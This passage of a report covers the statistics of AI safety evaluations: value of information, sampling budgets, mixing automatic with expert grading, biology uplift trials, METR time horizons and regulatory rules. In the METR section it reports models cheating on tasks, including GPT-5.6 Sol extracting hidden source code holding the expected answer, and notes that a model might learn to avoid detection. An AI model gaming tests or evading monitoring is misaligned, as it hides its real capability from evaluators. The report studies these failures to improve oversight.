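The interval from 800 trials still barely contains the 5% limit. The table also leaves out the cost of writing new long agent tasks. Running each of *ResearchGym*'s five problems 160 times would not produce 800 independent trials.

### What another result is worth

Testing is worth its price only if some possible result would change the decision. *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines the value of information as the expected reduction in the cost of a decision. If $a$ is the decision, $C$ its cost and $y$ the result of the test, this is

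$$\text{VoI} = \min_a E[C \mid a] \;-\; E_y\Bigl[\min_a E[C \mid a, y]\Bigr]$$

The first term is the expected cost of the best decision available now. The second is the expected cost if the developer waits for the result and then makes the best decision, averaged over all possible results.

Take the model with 7 harmful answers in 200, and suppose that its true rate is either 2%, which is safe, or 8%, which is not. The prior odds are even. Wrongly holding back a safe model costs one unit, and releasing an unsafe one costs 100, so the loss ratio is 100. The odds that the model is unsafe are

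$$\left(\frac{0.08}{0.02}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.92}{0.98}\right)^{193} \approx 0.083$$

which is a probability of about 7.7%. Releasing the model has an expected cost of 7.7 units. Holding it costs 0.92 units, the probability that it is safe. The developer should hold it, since release would require odds of 0.01 or less.

If the developer knew the true rate, it would release a model with a 2% rate, hold one with an 8% rate, and lose nothing. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth 0.92 units, which is the most any test can be worth.

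Now suppose the developer can buy 200 more prompts. The odds fall to 0.01 or less if these prompts draw 7 or fewer harmful answers. A 2% model would manage this 95.1% of the time and an 8% model 0.8% of the time. The expected cost after the test is then

$$0.923 \times 0.049 \;+\; 0.077 \times 0.0079 \times 100 \approx 0.11$$

The first part comes from safe models that the developer still holds back, and the second from unsafe models it releases by mistake. The test lowers the expected cost from 0.92 to 0.11, so it is worth about 0.82 units. If a wrongful hold costs $1 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $817,000 for the test, which might cost $4.

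Adding 33 prompts or fewer would be worth nothing, because even if every answer were harmless, the odds would stay above 0.01 and the developer would still hold the model. Fifty more prompts are worth 0.22 units, 100 are worth 0.54, and 400 are worth 0.91. Going from 200 to 400 adds only about 0.1 units, so a developer whose trials are expensive might reasonably stop at 200.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies deciding whether to fund AI projects. It recommends against a pilot if the expected value of the information is less than the pilot's cost, unless the company can state another reason for running it. It also recommends reporting each value with the experiment it describes. This is good advice for safety tests, because "more testing is worth 0.82 units" means little without the number of prompts and the loss ratio.

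### How the loss ratio changes the answer

The table repeats the calculation for other loss ratios, with a wrongful hold still costing one unit.

| Loss ratio | Best decision now | Value of perfect information | Value of 200 more prompts | Release afterwards if harmful answers are at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | release | 0.08 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 5 | release | 0.38 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 12 | release, barely | 0.92 | 0.88 | 8 |
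| 100 | hold | 0.92 | 0.82 | 7 |
| 1,000 | hold | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5 |
| 10,000 | hold | 0.92 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 100,000 | hold | 0.92 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 10 million | hold | 0.92 | 0 | no result is enough |

More testing is most valuable at a loss ratio of about 12, where the two decisions are about equally good. Below that, the developer is already fairly comfortable releasing the model. Far above it, even an excellent result from 200 prompts rarely justifies release, so a small test is less valuable even though the stakes are higher. The developer in the bottom row will hold the model whatever the test finds, and needs a much larger test or a different kind of evidence.

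### Why the choice of possible rates matters

These values depend heavily on the assumption that the true rate is either 2% or 8%. Two hundred prompts separate those rates well, and the calculation leaves out every rate in between, including 3.5%, which would fit the first result best.

With the flat prior used earlier, the model has a 21% probability of being at or over the 5% limit. A developer with a loss ratio of 100 should still hold the model back, and perfect information is still worth about 0.79 units. But 200 more prompts are worth only about 0.04 units, a twentieth of the earlier figure. The developer would release the model only if it gave 3 or fewer harmful answers in the new batch, which has about an 11% chance. Further testing would need roughly 2,000 more prompts to be worth half a unit.

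This makes no practical difference when prompts cost 2 cents each. If a wrongful hold costs $1 million, 0.04 units is about $41,000, and 200 prompts cost $4. But at $132 per run, a batch of 200 costs $26,400, so testing that looked clearly worthwhile becomes a close call. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation with a prior that includes rates near the limit before paying for expensive trials.

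Both versions also treat a model at 4.9% as harmless and one at 5.1% as a disaster. Real harm presumably rises gradually with the rate, so a mistake near the limit is less serious than these figures imply, and avoiding it is worth less.

### Benchmarks first, red teaming second

Developers can save money by running expensive tests only on models that look dangerous in cheap ones. Anthony Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley proposed this in 2024 for abilities that could help with weapons or cyber attacks. As Raman and colleagues summarise it, developers start with open benchmarks, and experts then red-team any model whose score suggests high potential for misuse. The red teams work in private, so they can use sensitive details that a public benchmark has to leave out.

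Suppose a benchmark run costs $500 and a red-team campaign costs $24,000. If a fifth of models score high enough on the benchmark to need a campaign, the average cost per model is $5,300, compared with $24,000 for running a campaign on every model.

Experts never test a dangerous model that scores low on the benchmark. If the benchmark flags 80% of dangerous models and the red-teaming campaign catches 90% of those it examines, the two stages together catch only 72%. With 10 dangerous models in every 100, the scheme saves about $1.9 million per 100 models but misses 1.8 more dangerous ones than red teaming everything would. The saving is worth it only if missing a dangerous model costs less than about $1 million, which is implausible when the risk is a biological weapon.

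Developers can remedy this by setting the benchmark's cut-off low. If the benchmark sends 60% of models to the experts, including 99% of the dangerous ones, the average cost rises to $14,900, but the scheme misses only 0.09 more dangerous models per 100. The break-even cost of a miss is then about $10 million. Developers could also red-team a random sample of low-scoring models, which is the only way to find out how many dangerous models the benchmark misses.

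The scheme saves nothing if every model scores high. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR's post, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. But the Active Site trial found no significant effect on novices' success across its three core laboratory tasks combined. Frontier models therefore score too high for these benchmarks to rule out danger, but a high score doesn't by itself show that novices get dangerous help.

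The post proposes staging human trials differently, with research groups running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each release. A developer might then release a model before the next trial and tighten its safeguards if the trial finds a problem. The post limits this to reversible decisions, which excludes releasing model weights openly, and to risks that are tolerable for a few months.

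### Cheaper runs and smaller benchmarks

Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of agent runs by stopping them when the outcome looks clear. Their program learns from other agents' past runs to predict success or failure at each step. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. This saved 33% of the tokens the agents read and 29% of those they wrote, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average.

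If this cuts costs by 30%, the same budget covers about 43% more trials and makes the interval about 16% narrower. That seems worthwhile for a capability score near 50%, but not for a 5% limit, where an error of one percentage point is large and more runs won't remove it. Such a program might also fail to predict the success of an agent that reaches a dangerous goal by an unusual route.

Ndzomga saves money by dropping tasks that nearly all earlier agents passed or failed. Keeping only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70% cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserves the ranking of agents. Absolute scores are harder to recover. Across the benchmarks, the best methods for choosing tasks explained 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest test but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. This matters little for a leaderboard, which only ranks agents,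 but a safety evaluation has to compare the score itself with a threshold.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

A new answer to an old prompt is cheap, while a new prompt may need an expert to write and check it. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best balance. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true rate between prompts, $\mu_w$ the average variance between answers to the same prompt, and $R$ the number of answers to each of $N$ prompts. The variance of the measured rate and the total budget are

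$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right), \qquad B = N(c_p + R\,c_g)$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of a prompt and $c_g$ the cost of an answer. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

The ratio $\mu_w/\sigma_b^2$ equals $(1-\rho)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If a prompt costs $20, an answer costs 2 cents and the correlation is 0.8, the best number of answers per prompt is about 16. A $2,000 budget then gives about as much information as 121 independent trials, compared with 100 if the testers ask each prompt once. For agent tasks that cost $20 to write and $1.50 to run, the best number at the same correlation is about two runs per task.

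Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that repeating the same problems without limit would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. They recommend running each problem two or three times in a pilot to measure the two variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

Testers can also vary the wording. *Position* (2025) advises using at least three phrasings of each question and as many questions as the remaining budget allows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a 30-question pilot on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, to divide a budget between new questions, new wordings and repeats. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so its plan added questions first and new wordings only once the questions ran out. A plan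 that used a single wording stopped improving at that point.

### Testing risky topics more heavily

Testers often know in advance which topics are more likely to draw harmful answers. In stratified sampling they divide the prompts into groups (strata), test each group separately and combine the rates according to each group's share of real use. If every trial costs the same, the variance is smallest when the number of prompts in group $h$ is proportional to

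$$W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $W_h$ is the group's share of use and $p_h$ its harm rate.

Suppose 90% of requests are on ordinary topics with a harm rate of 1%, and 10% are on risky topics with a rate of 26%. The overall rate is 3.5%. The most precise way to estimate it with 200 prompts is to use about 66 on the risky topics, rather than the 20 that would match their share of requests. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 380 prompts drawn at random.

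An error in the shares biases the combined rate. The plan also leaves only 134 prompts for ordinary topics, and there is about a one-in-four chance that none of them would produce a harmful answer, so the normal interval is unsuitable.

### Many automatic grades and a few expert ones

Expert graders are more reliable than AI graders but far more expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. An AI grades every answer, experts regrade a random share of them, and the average disagreement corrects the total. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use the estimate

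$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G_t + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi}\,(H_t - G_t)\right]$$

Here $G_t$ is the automatic grade of answer $t$, $H_t$ is the expert's grade, $\pi$ is the share of answers that experts check, and $\xi_t$ is 1 if an expert checked answer $t$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate weights each disagreement by $1/\pi$ to account for disagreements among the answers nobody checked. It is right on average however bad the AI grader is, as long as the experts are right and the checks are random.

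If an automatic grade costs $c_g$ and an expert grade $c_h$, the best share to check is

$$\pi^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E[(H-G)^2]}{\text{Var}(H) - E[(H-G)^2]}}$$

With grades of 0 and 1, $E[(H-G)^2]$ is simply the share of answers that the AI grades wrongly.

If a model's true harm rate is 5%, and an automatic grader catches 70% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the grader is wrong on 1.5% of answers. If an expert grade costs $10, and producing an answer and grading it automatically costs 2 cents, experts should check about 3% of the answers. A budget of $2,000 then covers about 6,200 answers and 190 expert checks, which together estimate the harm rate as precisely as about 560 expert-graded answers. Without the automatic grader, the same budget would pay for only 200 expert grades.

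The savings shrink quickly if the grader raises false alarms. If it also flags 1% of harmless answers, the same budget is worth about 360 expert grades. If it flags 4%, it is wrong more often than a grader that calls every answer harmless, and the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues would have experts grade everything. When harm is rare, a grader can therefore be right about 95% of the time and still be useless in this method. Turning its flags into calibrated probabilities would recover some of its value.

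In safety tests, the correction may depend on very few answers. In the example with no false alarms, the grader misses about 93 harmful answers, and the experts would check only about three of them on average. In about 6% of such tests they would check none, so the estimate would stay near 3.5% and nothing in the data would show that it was too low. A developer who wants to keep false clearance below 5% should pay for more expert checks than the formula suggests.

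Sending experts only the answers that the AI grader is unsure about would make this worse. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), human annotators found ten harmful answers that an automatic judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two much stronger models, each caught only one of the ten. Among the answers that the judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones. Referring doubtful cases to a better grader thus worked well, but did almost nothing about confident mistakes. (The human labels weren't certain either, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 answers.)

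*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies these ideas to testing whether a model's rate of unsafe answers exceeds a threshold, using an imperfect AI grader and a small set of human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which ranks models by human preference, finds that good AI grades reduce the number of human judgements needed but that some human sampling must continue.

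### When to buy something other than samples

More samples are poor value if the true rate is very close to the limit. An evaluation needs about 11,400 trials to have an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 4.5%. Those trials cost $228 for prompts at 2 cents each, $17,100 for agent runs at $1.50 each, and $1.5 million for runs at $132 each. The developer would spend that money to confirm that the model is barely acceptable. Announcing a gray region in advance avoids this expense.

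More prompts are also a poor use of money when bias is the larger error. The grader that misses 30% of harmful answers understates a 5% rate by 1.5 percentage points. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.3 points and the typical total error, $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{SE}^2}$, is about 2.0 points. Using 3,200 prompts cuts the standard error to 0.3 points but the total error only to about 1.5. The money would be better spent on human labels, stronger elicitation or a positive control.

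Finally, applying safeguards may cost less than measuring whether the model needs them. In the two-rate example, the developer who buys 200 more prompts still faces an expected cost of 0.11 units. If a filter would make the model safe at either rate, and its engineering and the legitimate requests it refuses cost less than 0.11 units in total, the developer should install it even if the extra prompts are free, though someone would still have to test the filter.

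This option exists only if the filter is ready. In its post, METR estimates that recent classifiers for blocking weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to build, and urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Using the filters early also gives developers time to make them refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions.

### Can a catastrophe have a price?

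Many people will object that nobody can put a price on a catastrophe, so a calculation that requires one is meaningless or indecent. Raman and colleagues support the practical part of this objection. They value quantitative risk estimates but accept that these may not be feasible for rare events with very large impacts. A developer could also choose a convenient loss ratio and present the result as science.

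However, the calculation needs only the ratio of the losses from the two errors, not a price for each, and a rough range is often enough. In the example, holding the model is the best decision for every loss ratio above about 12, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 100 or 100,000 can still agree not to release it yet. The table shows how much they would differ on the value of testing another 200 prompts.

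Developers judge how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay whenever they decide whether to release a model, even if they never state a ratio. A developer who releases a model while believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsafe is acting as if an unsafe release is less than about 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. If the loss from an unsafe release were infinite, no finite test could justify release, and there would be no point in testing.

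That reply counters the claim that pricing is impossible, but it doesn't address who picks the number. A regulator who doesn't trust developers to choose a loss ratio can instead set the highest acceptable rate of false clearance and let developers look for the cheapest test that meets it. Developers would then use prices to choose among more prompts, better graders and expert campaigns, but would have no say in how much danger the public should accept.

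## How developers and evaluators have handled unresolved results

Developers and outside evaluators have often had to act on unresolved results. Some applied stricter safeguards because they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold. Others decided that a model hadn't reached the threshold because a trial found no significant effect or because other evidence seemed reassuring.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

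In January 2024, OpenAI published an early controlled study of whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. In each group, some people had only the internet and the rest also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this a mild uplift at most and reported that the differences were not statistically significant.

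The dispute that followed was about the correction for multiple comparisons. Because the study measured many outcomes, OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. It acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if that had been the only outcome measured. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that OpenAI had found an important effect and failed to recognise it. Vaccaro and colleagues' objections to small samples and strict corrections both apply to this study.

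Both sides were arguing about whether the uplift differed from zero, not about how large it could be. Under the later 25-point Berkeley rule, accuracy would have to rise by 2.5 points out of 10 to reach the threshold. With about 25 biologists in each group, the one-sided upper bound on the uplift would be about 1.8 points if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2. It would stay below 2.5 for any standard deviation up to about 3.5. So the study probably showed that GPT-4's uplift in accuracy was below that threshold.

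### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, which took place in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

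The main outcome, fixed beforehand, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models and five without them completed all three. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had no intolerable-risk threshold, but we can compare its results with thresholds proposed elsewhere. We calculated the intervals in the table from the published counts and rates by combining the Wilson intervals of the two groups.

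| Outcome | With models | Without models | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 point | −10 to 7 points |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 points | −2 to 28 points |

For the core tasks, the interval easily excludes the Berkeley threshold of 25 points. But that threshold applies to every relevant stage of an attack. If cell culture counts as a stage, its result is unresolved, because the interval contains both zero and 25. The one-sided upper bound for cell culture is about 26 points, so the result narrowly fails the upper-bound rule.

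Measured as a ratio, the trial's results rule out the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues mention as a possible smallest effect of concern. The results don't rule out a doubling, but because the baseline is low, a doubling would add fewer than 7 percentage points, far below the Berkeley threshold.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that the AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement was 85.5%. A bell curve fitted to that interval on a logarithmic scale gives about a 13% probability that the AI models at least doubled the chance of success. If a doubling is intolerable, a loss ratio of 100 would require that probability to be below 1%.

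Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. Far fewer people succeeded. At the actual baseline of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise the success rate to about 17%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with 95% power, the level Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, would take roughly 440 people per group.

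The trial still provides more evidence than a finding of "no significant difference" alone. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended but before they knew who had used the models, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group.

They conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but probably gave a modest benefit. They advise against treating this as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But participants may have got less out of the models than a practised user would, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image.

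### Time horizons close to a level of concern

METR measures the difficulty of the software tasks that a model can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula behind these estimates, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

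where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's results. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on resampled data, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then individual attempts.

A time horizon can support a decision only if there is a threshold to compare it with. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implied a lower bound of 20 hours for that threshold. METR considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It projected that the time horizons of OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours for the next six months, and judged that level "still below what we consider necessary" for a catastrophe of either kind.

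That model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the result was clearly below 20 hours. METR had counted 14 of the 385 runs as failures because the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task. When METR instead counted successful cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes and the upper end of the interval rose to 17.4 hours, still below 20 hours.

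Later results were less clear. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers at METR (2026) insisted in a post on its limits that readers take the interval seriously, and admitted to having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

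| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Both published intervals contain 20 hours, and the upper end of the second is more than five years of full-time work. The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 20. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changing how cheating was scored had raised the estimate by less than 50%.

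None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that steals the answer to a long task hasn't shown that it could do the task, but counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't have. Discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

Despite the unresolved result, METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research.

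This is a reasonable way to use other evidence, because full automation of AI research is a much higher bar than a 20-hour time horizon. But it depends heavily on the trend continuing, and a threshold test is supposed to detect a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI, whose model was under test, also supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

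METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents, which suggests that worse behaviour would also come to light. If a later model misbehaved much less, the result would be harder to interpret and METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026 and reported only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from current ones, but not precisely enough for numerical comparisons.

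An estimate of "at least 16 hours" gives only a lower limit on a model's capability, whereas a clean safety test gives only an upper limit. A model with only a lower limit can never pass the upper-bound rule, however harmless it is, but it would pass the lower-bound rule if the threshold were above 16 hours. When a test is this close to its ceiling, the outcome depends almost entirely on the choice of rule rather than on the model's actual ability.

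### Why METR needs longer tasks

METR's test set has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs on the longer tasks. Running the same tasks more times would be the easiest way to enlarge the sample, but it would barely narrow the confidence interval.

METR's results for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, show why. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had about a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the correlation between runs of the same task was about 0.67. Six runs of one task then provide as much information as 1.4 independent runs, and no number of runs would provide more than 1.5 would.

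New tasks of the same lengths would help more. According to METR's post on modelling choices, task selection is the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five AI research tasks, on which the model had done especially well.

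Even many more two-hour tasks would not show whether a model's time horizon is 15 hours or 50. METR needs tasks on both sides of the length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Otherwise the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner.

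The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. Many have no successful human attempts, so researchers estimate how long a person would need. 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR suspects that most estimates for the longest tasks are too high. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

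Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time, since a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks that took a person more than 20 hours. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two of them, and the model failed all five attempts at each. Those ten failures support the low estimate for that model, but two tasks are a tiny sample of work that takes a person that long.

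A stricter standard of reliability would worsen the shortage of tasks. METR estimates that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range, which is consistent with the rule of three.

### Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards when a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy such weapons. The company said it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule that out as it had for earlier models. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under its ordinary safeguards.

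Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, participants using Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%. This gain of 38 percentage points is well above the Berkeley threshold. Anthropic judged uplift by the ratio of the scores, about 2.5, so the choice to use a difference or a ratio affected how close the model appeared to the threshold.

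The Active Site trial began about a month later and gave its participants models from the Opus 4 series. Its modest results don't settle whether Anthropic's precaution was necessary. The trial measured laboratory work, with materials provided, while Anthropic's threshold also covers obtaining and using a weapon. The results also didn't rule out a doubling of novices' success, and Anthropic's policy doesn't give a number for "significantly" to compare with the interval.

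OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but as a precaution it treated the system as having High capability in biology and applied the safeguards for that level. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described its deep research model as "on the cusp" of being able to give novices such help, according to METR's comparison of company policies.

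In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Less than a month later, it announced that the model had met that threshold. The precaution was justified in this case, but one case can't show how often that happens.

In other cases, developers have announced that a model has not reached a threshold. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI described the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level, and said it expected later models to reach that level soon. The model had scored 76% and 80% on two of OpenAI's cyber tests and completed 7 of 8 exercises in a third. OpenAI's internal safety advisers recommended harder tests. The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, had more reassuring results and found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less.

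Seven successes in eight exercises give a Wilson interval of about 53% to 98%. Without a published score to compare with that range, outsiders can't tell whether the result was below the threshold or unresolved.

The same system card treats the model as High in biology, "like other recent models". OpenAI thus treated doubt as a reason to classify the model as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. This may be justified, because a biological attack could kill many people, while many cyber attacks are easier to recover from. Strict cyber safeguards would also interfere with ordinary work in a model built for programming. The loss ratio described earlier may therefore be lower for cybersecurity. But a company that uses a different burden of proof for each danger should explain the difference, so that others can judge whether commercial interests influenced it.

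Outsiders often can't check these decisions because companies and researchers keep much of the evidence private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with specialists, and the research teams did not expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. Published studies often leave out important details of their methods for the same reasons.

### What regulators ask for

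Under the EU's code of practice, at least one of the risk tiers a developer defines must be one its model has not reached, according to the text that METR reproduces. Developers therefore have to describe the next level of danger even after a model has crossed the previous one.

The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the code doesn't give a figure. It must allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards, such as uncertainty caused by weak elicitation. The code's examples of sound testing include using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power, but it doesn't set minimum values for these.

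Under the code, developers may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the upper-bound rule does. But because the code doesn't specify a confidence level or minimum power, two developers could apply very different rules to the same result and both claim to have followed the code. Signing is voluntary, although developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act.

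California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and to comply with their own published frameworks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. Whether releasing a model after an unresolved result breaks this law depends largely on what the developer promised. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed use loose phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

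NIST's 2026 guidance on evaluation, which is advisory, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Accuracy on the wider set needs a wider confidence interval. METR resamples whole families of tasks, so its intervals are for the wider set. A threshold on what a model can do in the world also concerns the wider set, so a developer who reports only the interval for the benchmark's own questions will conclude too often that a result is clearly above or below the threshold.

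### Should "cannot rule out" count as "crossed"?

The best argument for treating the two alike is that delay has little value when models improve quickly. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compared the result with trends in which time horizons double every four or seven months. On those trends, an error of a factor of two equals four to seven months of progress. If a model's upper bound is above the threshold and its estimate is half of it, an average successor will probably cross the threshold within that time. A developer who applies safeguards now is only a few months early, whereas building longer tasks or running another laboratory trial could take longer than that. The earlier arguments for the upper-bound rule also apply, since a high loss ratio favours caution and developers would have a reason to improve their tests.

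One objection is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. It could describe a probability of 1% or 50%, and a developer who tests badly can truthfully say it about almost any model. Taken literally, the rule would have treated GPT-5.6 Sol as above any time-horizon threshold, because one way of scoring its runs gave no upper bound. Treating a model as above OpenAI's Critical threshold would require safeguards during development as well as before release. Halting work on a model because it cheated on a test of something else seems hard to defend when other evidence places it well below the threshold.

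If every new model is labeled High in biology as a precaution, governments and researchers also can't use the label to tell which models really help novices. Safeguards block some legitimate work, and a company that has already applied them has less reason to pay for a trial that might show they weren't needed. The Active Site trial partly answers this last concern, because one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had already begun to take such precautions.

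Most of these objections are to declaring the threshold crossed, and they have less force against applying the safeguards. Anthropic separated the two for Opus 4 by activating the stricter protections while saying openly that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Other developers could do the same and also publish the interval, the probability they assign to a crossing, and the evidence that would lead them to remove the safeguards. Precaution would then be the default for filters and security measures, which a developer can later relax. Stopping development altogether is a much greater sacrifice, so it should require a higher probability of a crossing than a mere failure to rule one out implies. An unresolved result should be enough to prevent the open release of model weights.
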